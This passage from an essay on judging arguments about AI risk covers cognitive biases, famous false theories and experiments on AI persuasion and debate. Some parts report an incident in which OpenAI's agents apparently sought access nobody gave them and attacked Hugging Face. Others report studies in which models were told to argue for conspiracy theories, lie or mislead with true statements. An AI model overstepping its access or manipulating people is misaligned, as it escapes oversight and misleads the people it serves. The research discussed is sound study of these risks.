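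Names can create the same problem. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg et al., 2018) mentions research showing that people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing they explain. "Instrumental convergence" is a name for the claim that very different goals all give an AI system reason to gain power. An author who wrote only that AI systems will seek power because of instrumental convergence would be restating the claim. A critic who explained the warnings only as "hype" would be doing much the same.

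### Feeling that one understands

The case for AI catastrophe depends on how things work, and people are particularly bad at judging how well they understand mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote out, step by step, how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings had fallen.

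Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing can also make people less sure that they understand unrelated things.

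There is some dispute about what people are getting wrong. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may be answering an easier question. Somebody who can connect a phone to a speaker might say she knows how Bluetooth works and mean only that she can use it. If so, part of the fall in ratings comes from people realising what the question meant. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* raises the possibility that we rely on experts so easily that we mistake knowledge we could get from them for knowledge we have. It argues that this illusion leads laypeople to overrate their ability to settle disputes between specialists.

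A warning about AI would create this illusion only if it described a mechanism smoothly enough that the reader thought she could explain it herself. She might feel that she understands how training could give a system goals that nobody intended, then find that she can only repeat that phrase when she tries to explain it to a friend. A dismissal could rely on a mechanism that seems too obvious to need describing, such as switching the system off. Picturing a switch is easier than explaining who would switch off which computers and how they would know that no copies were running elsewhere.

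People who notice a gap in their understanding don't necessarily change their beliefs. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how the policies would work. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three attempts to replicate this. Their participants said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become less extreme.

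### When simple writing makes experts seem unnecessary

Popular science writing can add to the problem. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues in which laypeople read arguments for medical claims. One version was full of technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. Readers of the easier version agreed with the claims more, were more confident in their own judgement and were less keen to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* summarises a decade of similar studies, several of which found the same three effects.

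The extra agreement may be partly reasonable. Someone who can't follow an argument gets little evidence from it, so she has less reason to change her mind. Losing interest in expert advice is harder to defend, because translating the terms didn't make the medical question simpler.

An accessible book about AI would have this effect if it used easier words but left the disputed question as difficult as before. A newspaper column explaining in plain English why there is nothing to worry about could have it too. Neither writer would be wrong to write clearly, but the reader would be mistaken if she took following the argument as a sign that she could judge it.

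### Explanations written by AI

It used to take some knowledge of a subject to explain it fluently. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that people have long treated a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding, and that language models now produce such explanations whether or not they have the competence normally behind them. A layperson stuck on Carlsmith's third premise can have a chatbot explain it in seconds, as simply as she likes.

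The early evidence on whether this misleads people is mixed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI system's wrong answers to problems. People who had no idea how to solve a problem judged the answers more accurately when they saw an explanation with the solution than when they saw the solution alone. But for people who half knew the subject, a summary of the system's reasoning was the least helpful explanation, and a list of points for and against the answer was the most helpful. This second finding is relevant to someone who has read one book about AI risk, since she probably half knows the subject.

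Researchers have also tested whether explanations help people predict what an AI system will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made people both more confident and more accurate. By contrast, *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions poorly. Both experiments measured accuracy, which is essential because a feeling of understanding doesn't show whether an explanation worked. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of technical charts made people feel they understood the charts better, whatever their experience, but it gives overconfidence as a possible reason.

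A layperson who asks a chatbot for its own opinion of AI risk may also be misled by the reasons it gives. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that many people, especially those who knew little about language models, thought the reasons in ChatGPT's answers partly reflected how it had reached those answers. Other research has often found that such reasons don't faithfully reflect the model's process, and users can't check whether they do. She can still assess the reasons as an argument, but shouldn't treat them as a report of how the chatbot reached its opinion.

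### Detailed stories

Detail can make a prediction more believable and less probable at the same time. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

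Critics have objected that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The wording does affect the error rate. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's own versions, about a health survey, 65% of people made the error when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of a hundred fitted each description.

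These objections are weaker against another of their experiments, in which nobody saw both options. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations. The estimates averaged 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

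A text about AI would have this effect only if it described a specific chain of events and the reader treated the story as a forecast rather than an illustration. If she gives a 3% chance to a story in which AI agents escape from a company, recruit newer models and take permanent control from humanity by 2040, but only 2% to humanity losing control to AI in any way by then, one of her numbers is wrong. She may have learned of a route she hadn't thought of, in which case she should raise the 2%, or the story may only have been vivid, in which case she should lower the 3%. Similarly, the forecasters who read about Poland might have been the more accurate group if the others had failed to imagine what could cause a break in relations.

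Reassuring stories can have the same effect. Suppose an early accident frightens the public, governments agree on rules, companies obey them, and engineers use the extra time to solve the remaining problems. Each step might seem likely given the ones before it, but if each has a 70% chance, the chance of all four is only about 24%. That figure understates the chance of a good outcome, because people could stay in control in other ways. The probability of a single takeover story likewise understates the chance of a bad outcome.

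The same events can seem more probable when told as a story than when listed as premises with percentages. The story can lead readers to overestimate the probability, but splitting the argument into premises can also lead them to underestimate it, as Carlsmith worried. A reader who has seen only one version could write out the other before settling on a number.

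## Which false theories have convinced educated people?

The false theories that have convinced educated people are much better made than the bad arguments psychologists write for experiments, which are usually short and about something like exams or cats. Their authors spent years developing them, gathering evidence and preparing replies to critics. The four examples below show why people believed such theories and how hard it would have been for a layperson to find the mistake.

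### Velikovsky's planets and pharaohs

The psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky wrote books that convinced Alexander as a young man. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he argued that Jupiter ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to the Earth in about the 15th century BC and caused worldwide disasters. He also claimed that Mars came close in the 8th and 7th centuries BC. In *Ages in Chaos* (1952), he argued that historians had misdated Egypt's history by about five centuries relative to Israel's.

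His evidence for the comet came largely from myths. Peoples as far apart as India and Mexico, who had apparently never met, told stories that he could read as reports of the same events. If the stories were independent, it was hard to see how they could all be wrong. After he moved the Egyptian dates, Egyptian texts and Bible stories that had seemed unrelated appeared to describe the same plagues and the same queen. He also correctly predicted that Venus would be hot and that Jupiter would emit radio noise. Carleton University's *Immanuel Velikovsky*, a course page that scores his predictions against those of astronomers, gives him the point for the temperature of Venus.

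Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* topped the *New York Times* bestseller list for eleven weeks. By the 1960s college students were reading him widely and he was a popular speaker on campuses, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Pseudoscience Wars*, a history of the affair. *Some Should Not Be Heard* (Wasserman, 1977) relays Isaac Asimov's complaint that Velikovsky's style convinces laymen he knows astronomy. The astronomer Carl Sagan recalled that a distinguished professor of Semitic studies thought Velikovsky's ancient history was nonsense but was impressed by his astronomy, while Sagan's own reaction was more or less the reverse.

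Velikovsky's astronomy was badly wrong. A planet passing as close to Earth as he claimed would have disrupted the Moon's nearly circular orbit. Ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica show no trace of a global catastrophe at the time he proposed, and the air on Venus is mostly carbon dioxide, not the hydrocarbons his theory required. His successful predictions were also weaker evidence than they seemed. An astronomer had published an essentially correct argument for a hot Venus ten years before Velikovsky's book, and Venus is hot because of sunlight and a thick atmosphere, not because it formed recently. But a layperson following the news could easily have been misled, because the popular press mistakenly reported that Mariner 2, a space probe launched in 1962, had found hydrocarbons on Venus.

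Watching experts debate Velikovsky might not have helped either. In 1974 the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited him to face his critics, and Rose, a supporter of his, recorded the exchanges in *Transcripts of the Morning and Evening Sessions of the A.A.A.S. Symposium*. Peter Huber, a statistician who studied ancient astronomical records, conceded that Velikovsky had been right to reject three ancient eclipses that an astronomer had cited against him in 1951. Huber then offered stronger evidence, an eclipse recorded in Chinese annals for July 709 BC. If you use a Babylonian eclipse of 136 BC to work out how the Earth's rotation has changed, and calculate backwards, you find that the Chinese eclipse was total at the capital. This makes it unlikely that Mars disturbed the Earth afterwards. But when Velikovsky asked whether the annals mentioned the place, Huber admitted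 that they didn't, and the audience laughed.

Huber reasonably inferred that the location was the capital, because the annals identify other eclipses as having occurred in the provinces. But Velikovsky gave the more impressive performance, and few people in the room could have known that Huber had the better argument.

A lay reader could have found some of Velikovsky's errors. He took the birth of Athena from the head of Zeus as a memory of Venus leaving Jupiter, but any dictionary of mythology would show that the Greek counterpart of Venus was Aphrodite. Finding that error would still leave hundreds of other coincidences to explain. Leroy Ellenberger, who first read Velikovsky in 1969 and became a senior editor of a journal devoted to him, began to have serious doubts only in 1982.

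### A chess champion and the missing thousand years

Anatoly Fomenko, a distinguished Moscow mathematician, believes that all accepted history before AD 1000 was invented later. According to his New Chronology, Renaissance authors forged the Greek and Roman classics, Jesus lived in the eleventh century, and the Mongol Empire was actually a Russian empire that ruled most of the world. Halperin (2011) calls the theory ludicrous in *False Identity and Multiple Identities in Russian History*, but grants that it looks impressively comprehensive and coherent at first glance. He cites a commentator who estimated that 30% of Russians sympathise with it.

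Fomenko's methods look like science. He counts how many words two chronicles devote to each year, and if the graphs match, he concludes that one chronicle is based on the other. He compares dynasties by the lengths of reigns and the timing of marriages and births, and treats a close match as proof that the earlier dynasty is a phantom copy of the later one. He also has answers ready for carbon dating, which he dismisses as accurate only to within thousands of years, and for tree-ring dating, which he says depends on the old chronology.

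Fomenko's best-known convert was Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player. *Garry Kasparov Interview from 2001* (Taylor, 2001) notes that he wrote a supportive preface for one of Fomenko's books in 1998, and the chess historian Winter has collected press reports in which Kasparov describes himself as part of the team. Kasparov explains what persuaded him in *Mathematics of the Past*, which shows how a very clever person reasons in a field he doesn't know. He doubted that the Romans could have run an empire without maps or banks, or that their soldiers could have marched twenty miles in six hours under heavy loads. He also argued that England's population grew from 4 million in the 15th century to 62 million in the 20th, doubling about every 120 years. At that rate, England would have had only 10,000 to 15,000 people when Rome fell, although historians say it had hundreds of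 thousands.

Anyone can test this last argument by extending it further back in time. At the same growth rate, England would have had two inhabitants in about 1000 BC, long after people built Stonehenge. The argument wrongly assumes that populations grow at a constant rate. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's people, yet Kasparov defends the assumption by saying there is no evidence that growth ever fell to disastrous levels. A committed believer could reply that archaeologists have misdated Stonehenge and that chroniclers invented the plague, but the reader would then see that defending the theory requires rejecting other historical evidence.

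Fomenko's own statistics are harder to check. Halperin reports that Fomenko treats dates as equal when they are only close, and merges several rulers into one or splits one into several to improve the fit. Even without these adjustments, some dynasties would match by luck. A hundred dynasties make 4,950 pairs, so if each pair has a one in a thousand chance of looking alike by luck, we should expect about five matches. A lay reader who sees only those five can't tell how many comparisons failed. But she could notice that the theory requires her to discard carbon dating, tree rings, handwriting and watermarks, and that specialists in every subject Fomenko touches, including nearly all the mathematicians, reject his work there.

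She could also compare cranks, as Alexander did. *Forgeries, Fakes, and Phantom Time* (Lee, 2025) discusses Velikovsky, who wanted to move the pharaohs' dates by five hundred years, alongside Fomenko, who thinks the pharaohs were medieval Russians.

### Duesberg and the South African government

Peter Duesberg was harder to dismiss because he was an expert on the family of viruses that includes HIV. He was a Berkeley professor known for his research on how viruses cause cancer in birds. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that AIDS came from recreational drugs and, later, from AZT, the first drug doctors used against it. He pointed to real puzzles. The virus seemed to infect too few immune cells to destroy the immune system, people fell ill years after infection, and many early American patients had been heavy drug users.

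People with haemophilia provided a good test. Many caught HIV from contaminated clotting factor, but Duesberg replied that the clotting factor itself damaged their immune systems. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues compared British patients with severe haemophilia who had and hadn't caught the virus. Both groups had used clotting factor. Among those without HIV, about 8 in every 1,000 died each year, the same as before the epidemic. Among those with it, the rate had reached 81 in every 1,000 by 1991–92. A layperson could follow this comparison in a minute if she came across it, but before 1995 she would have found Duesberg's reply difficult to answer.

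Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, had trained as an economist. He read for himself the work of dissenters who disputed that HIV causes AIDS, and in 2000 he set up a panel with scientists from both sides. This would usually seem admirably open-minded. That July, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that the evidence for HIV as the cause of AIDS was "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". Mbeki's government still withdrew support from clinics that gave pregnant women AZT to protect their babies from infection, and it restricted a donated supply of nevirapine, which has the same use.

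Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that these policies caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV as a result. They compared the number of people South Africa treated with the number it could feasibly have treated, judging partly by what Botswana and Namibia achieved. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead used South Africa's Western Cape province, which defied the national policy, as her comparison and estimated 343,000 deaths from 1999 to 2007. The similar results make both estimates more credible, although both depend on how quickly a willing government could have expanded treatment. Both also measure the harm from the policies, which Duesberg's argument didn't cause alone, since Mbeki distrusted drug companies and resented what he saw as racist ideas about African sexuality. But if Mbeki had decided that he couldn't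 judge virology and sided with the 5,000, many more people would probably have lived.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich's argument is the closest of the four to the case for AI catastrophe, because he was a Stanford biologist warning about a disaster and many other scientists agreed with him. Ehrlich, who studied butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

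The premises of Ehrlich's argument were true. The world's population was growing at 2.1% a year, fast enough to double in 33 years. Farmland was limited, and India had just come through a severe food crisis. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisits a more dramatic forecast by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it reached infinity on that date. Their formula gave about 3.6 billion people for 1975, when the true figure was about 4.1 billion, so for a while the formula looked too cautious.

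Ehrlich wrongly assumed, without saying so, that harvests couldn't keep up with population growth. India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. Birth rates also fell, and the world's population growth rate peaked in 1968, the year *The Population Bomb* came out. Famines killed millions of people over the following decades, but nowhere near hundreds of millions in any one decade.

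To spot Ehrlich's error in 1968, a lay reader would have needed to know about plant breeding, and an agronomist would have been a better guide than Ehrlich, who specialized in butterflies. By the early 1970s, the reader could have looked up the harvests. Ehrlich also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who wagered in 1980 that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper in 1990 after inflation. The bet is weaker evidence against Ehrlich than people often suppose, because it was about metal prices rather than famines, and economists later found that he would have won over most ten-year periods in the 20th century.

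Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recalls that Ehrlich wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men who already had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. The title overstates his error, since the population did more than double, but a person who accepted his argument could have ended up supporting something terrible to prevent a famine that never came.

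### Two strange claims that were true

In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Like Velikovsky, he was an outsider who collected coincidences from many fields. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. Geologists had good objections. The forces he suggested were far too weak to move continents, and he thought North America and Europe were separating at about 250 centimetres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast. Most specialists rejected the theory until the 1960s, when studies persuaded them that the sea floor was spreading.

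A layperson who rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift would have been wrong for half a century with almost no consequences. The mistake mattered more for geologists, who could have spent some of that time looking for the mechanism. This is one reason a society needs some people to take strange arguments seriously, even if most don't.

Refusing to be persuaded by arguments did more harm in early 2020. On 26 January Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb, who study complex systems and risk, published a short note on the new coronavirus. They argued that it could spread explosively through a connected world, that early estimates of its spread and deadliness were likely to be too low, and that governments should restrict travel at once because waiting for better data could be ruinous. Four days later the World Health Organization declared an emergency but advised against travel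 restrictions. American health officials were still telling the public well into February that their immediate risk was low.

A layperson could have checked part of the case against the official counts. China had reported fewer than 300 cases by 20 January and more than 7,700 by the 30th. Some of that rise came from better testing, and she couldn't have learned from the counts whether other countries would contain their outbreaks. But acting on the warning only meant buying some extra food and medicine and perhaps cancelling a trip. Someone who ignored it because it sounded hysterical lost several weeks in which to prepare. For governments the stakes were much larger. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that if the United States had introduced its March restrictions one week earlier, it would have avoided more than 30,000 deaths by early May. That figure comes from a model,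 but the delay would have been serious even if the true number were a fraction of that.

Like the outsiders, many epidemiologists were alarmed in January. A person who deferred to those epidemiologists rather than to public reassurances would have done well.

### Features that don't separate them

False theories don't have a style that distinguishes them from true ones. Velikovsky and Fomenko both amassed coincidences that looked independent but weren't, because each man had chosen all of his himself. Duesberg selected evidence too, and relied heavily on old data. All three had an answer to every objection. But Wegener, who was right about continental drift, also amassed coincidences, and his critics also accused him of picking facts that suited him. He had answers to objections too, as a true theory should, though some of his were bad.

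Knowing that someone is a dissenter doesn't help much in judging whether they are right, either. By 1971 the dissenter in geology was Arthur Meyerhoff, a petroleum geologist who knew far more geology than Wegener had. He argued, wrongly, that moving continents would have made coal and ice ages impossible.

A more useful difference is how each theory fared when people who weren't testing it found new evidence. Oceanographers mapping the magnetism of the sea floor found support for Wegener's idea. Velikovsky's followers had to explain away the ice cores, and Fomenko has to explain away nearly every method of dating. This test took about fifty years in Wegener's case, so it doesn't help someone who has to decide this month.

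Ehrlich's argument and the coronavirus warning are the hardest pair to tell apart. According to both, something harmful was growing exponentially and nothing would stop it in time. The difference was whether people could respond faster than the problem grew. Population took 33 years to double, while new wheat spread across India in about five. The virus doubled within days, and governments took weeks to act.

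### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Alexander's experience with Velikovsky makes strange arguments look worthless, while Wegener's case makes them look like neglected genius. Nobody picked these cases at random. People remember Velikovsky for persuading millions and Wegener for being right, so we can't use them to estimate how often strange, well-argued claims are true.

Suppose people have made 1,000 such claims, of which 20 were true. If historians remember all 20 true claims and only the 20 most notorious false ones, half of the remembered claims are true, although the real rate is 2%. A sceptic who collects only embarrassing failures from the same 1,000 gets a rate of zero. People also remember pandemic warnings selectively. In 2005 a United Nations official warned that bird flu could kill up to 150 million people, but few people who list the warnings of January 2020 mention that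 one.

Lists of failed predictions of catastrophe are biased toward making warnings look unreliable. In 1974, chemists warned that gases in aerosol cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out the gases and the worst never happened, so a careless list-maker could count the warning as a false alarm. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of such predictions will contain only failures, however dangerous the world is.

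In a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged only four to be clearly false. Most of the others concerned real risks or questions that were still open. This is evidence against the idea that warnings usually turn out to be nonsense. But most of these warnings were about particular chemicals, foods and diseases, so we can infer little from their record about predictions that civilisation will end.

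### Where AI risk belongs

A reference class is a group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is, and much of the public argument about AI risk is over which class to use. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared people who fear AI with the apocalyptic cults of the past. Ehrlich is a better example for the sceptics than any cult, because he had credentials, a plausible mechanism and respectable supporters. He extended a trend, underestimated how people would adapt, and called for drastic measures. Someone who expects regulators and companies to respond to early AI failures could say that Yudkowsky and Soares also underestimate adaptation. Ehrlich gave dates for his predictions, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes only a conditional claim, which the passing of any particular year can't refute.

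People who are worried about AI can reply that Velikovsky and Fomenko had almost no support from specialists, whereas the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave something like human extinction a 5% chance. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a public warning about the technology they build. Like the epidemiologists who raised the alarm in January 2020, they are warning about their own field, while Velikovsky was a psychoanalyst writing about astronomy. People who are worried can also claim some success in prediction, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went after access nobody had given them, as theorists had expected. A sceptic might answer that Velikovsky was right that Venus is hot. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the agents acted for roughly the reason the theorists gave, whereas Velikovsky was wrong about why Venus is hot. But a break-in at one company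 confirms only an early step in the argument and doesn't settle the last one.

The choice of reference class can matter more than anything in the argument. A reader who groups AI risk with failed prophecies might start at a probability of 0.5%, while one who groups it with technical warnings from specialists might start at 10%. If both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the first ends up at about 2% and the second at about 31%. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and each can find another historical example to support their starting point.

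In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that such comparisons are unreliable when the new thing differs from the old ones in the ways that matter. The objection is fair, but Ehrlich could have made it too. A more useful question is whether people can correct the problem faster than it grows, which is what separates Ehrlich's case from the coronavirus. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, because new technology spreads slowly through the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would leave no time for a second attempt. The events of July 2026 partly support both sides, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, but OpenAI's earlier repairs hadn't stopped the agents from exchanging messages.

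## Does the true side persuade better when an AI argues the case?

Velikovsky, Fomenko and Duesberg each spent years building a case, but a language model can write one in seconds for either side of almost any question. This lets researchers run a new kind of experiment, in which they randomly assign the same model to argue the true or the false side and measure which side persuades more people. If being right makes a case much more convincing, the true side should persuade many more people.

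### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran three studies with 2,724 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot to kill John F. Kennedy, and rated its likelihood of being true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75. Each person then discussed the theory by text with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is much weaker than today's best. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. The case against theories like these is usually much better, although some conspiracy theories turn out to be true.

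The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one, a difference that could be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84) and said they had learned more from them. That may be partly because the arguments against a theory challenged something they half believed. The second study used ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards, which made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one.

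One result suggests that the truth helped, though it doesn't show in the averages. In the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, but only 8% did when it argued for one. Changes this large were therefore twice as common when the AI had the better side, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only when they looked through the results afterwards, so it needs to be replicated.

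People who had heard an AI argue for a theory were then told that it had misled them, and they talked to a second AI that corrected its false claims. In the first study, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The new beliefs were easy to remove, but these people had followed two AIs in opposite directions within half an hour, much as the young Alexander followed Velikovsky and then his critics. The researchers also told them which AI to distrust, and a reader with two books about AI risk has no such help.

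In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.8 when it argued for one. This is the paper's best evidence that truth has an advantage, though the way listeners responded to the arguments explains only part of the gap. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Without them, the average rise works out at about 8 points, much closer to the 11.2-point drop.

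### Misleading with true statements

In the third study, an AI fact-checker rated the accuracy of the model's claims at an average of 90 out of 100 when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and 91 when it argued against one. The model could therefore strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory while saying little that was false. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

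Someone could mislead people into doubting the Moon landings using only true statements, such as that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that NASA probably erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk, and that nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A reader who looked up each statement would find nothing wrong, and might never learn that other recordings survive or that scientists in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

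AI risk is just as easy a subject to mislead people about using only true statements. An alarming account of the Hugging Face attack could leave out that OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises, and a reassuring one could leave out that OpenAI had tried to fix the problem the week before and failed. As with other filtered evidence, readers are most likely to find the missing facts in an account by someone on the other side.

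### Cases packed with facts

In the largest study of AI persuasion so far, facts worked better than stories or appeals to people's values. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence, and measured how far people's opinions moved relative to a control group. Models told to supply information moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

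Most methods that made a model more persuasive also made it produce more factual claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the different versions and instructions, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In fact-checking, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate when it was instructed to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were false, compared with about one false claim in an average conversation.

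The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce a lot of facts quickly probably gets more of them wrong.

Political opinions often have no correct answer, so this study can't show whether the true side has an advantage. But it is still relevant to someone impressed by a fact-filled essay on AI risk. Many accurate and relevant facts can make a good case, but she would also be impressed if a third of them were wrong. She could pick five claims at random and look them up. If 30% of the claims were wrong, she would have an 83% chance of picking at least one wrong claim. She should choose the claims herself, because an author's favourite examples are likely to be the most reliable.

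Listeners seem to notice few false claims without help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had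 shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### What being persuaded is worth

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at moving quiz-takers towards right answers and towards wrong ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people puzzles, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. After answering, people talked to an adviser who argued for the other answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a similar study on claims about COVID-19, with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views of the disease. The table converts their results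 into likelihood ratios, and its last column applies each ratio to a reader's starting estimate of 5%.

| Adviser and listeners | Persuaded when adviser was right | Persuaded when adviser was wrong | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, puzzles, unsure listeners | 76% | 82% | 0.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5, puzzles, mostly confident listeners | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 6.1% |
| Human, puzzles, mostly confident listeners | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 9.4% |
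| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 75% | 51% | 1.5 | 7.2% |

Each row is based on about 120 to 220 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The first row is consistent with no difference, and the gap between GPT-5 and the human advisers could be due to chance. But none of the AI advisers was much more persuasive when it was right. The fact that an AI changed someone's mind is therefore very weak evidence that it was correct.

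The researchers told the human advisers which answer to defend, and about half the time it was not the answer the advisers had chosen themselves. When advisers had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, they persuaded only 26% of people. They may have shown listeners that they didn't believe their case. People often argue badly for a case they don't believe or understand, which gives listeners a useful clue, but a language model can argue fluently for an answer it would reject if asked the question directly.

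Experience with an adviser helps only if people find out when it was wrong. In another of the puzzle experiments, an AI argued for the wrong answer four times in a row and then tried to talk people out of a correct answer they were very sure of. It succeeded with 21% of those who had seen the right answer after each round, and with 48% of those who hadn't. People who ask a chatbot whether AI will cause a catastrophe are like the second group, because they aren't shown the right answer afterwards.

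### Two advisers instead of one

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

In an early test, people were better at picking the true answer after watching AIs debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories that they hadn't read but their AI advisers had. People chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time with no help, 78% after questioning one adviser that was equally likely to be defending either answer, and 88% after a debate between two advisers. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to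 more correct verdicts, while a more persuasive lone adviser led to fewer.

However, a computer program checked the advisers' quotations and marked the ones that appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot. Later experiments without a hidden text have had smaller or mixed results. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debates raised accuracy on the COVID-19 claims from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser barely changed it (61% before and 60% after). The debates helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Among those with mainstream views, this switch happened in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and 9% of sessions with a debate.

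In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on obscure scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and was too small to be sure that 57.6% beats guessing.

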